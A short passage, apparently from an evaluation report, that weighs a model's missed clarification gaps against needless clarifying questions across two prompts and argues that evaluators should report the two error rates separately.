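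Accuracy gives a missed gap and a needless question equal weight, which few users would. Over the same 1,000 requests, Sonnet 3.5 catches 144 more gaps with the moderate prompt and interrupts users 336 more times. The moderate prompt is therefore the better choice if catching a gap is worth more than about 2.3 interruptions. That threshold falls to 1.3 if half of the requests are unclear and rises to 7.3 if only 5% are. If evaluators publish the two error rates separately, readers can redo this calculation with their own share of unclear requests and their own judgment of how many interruptions a caught gap is worth.
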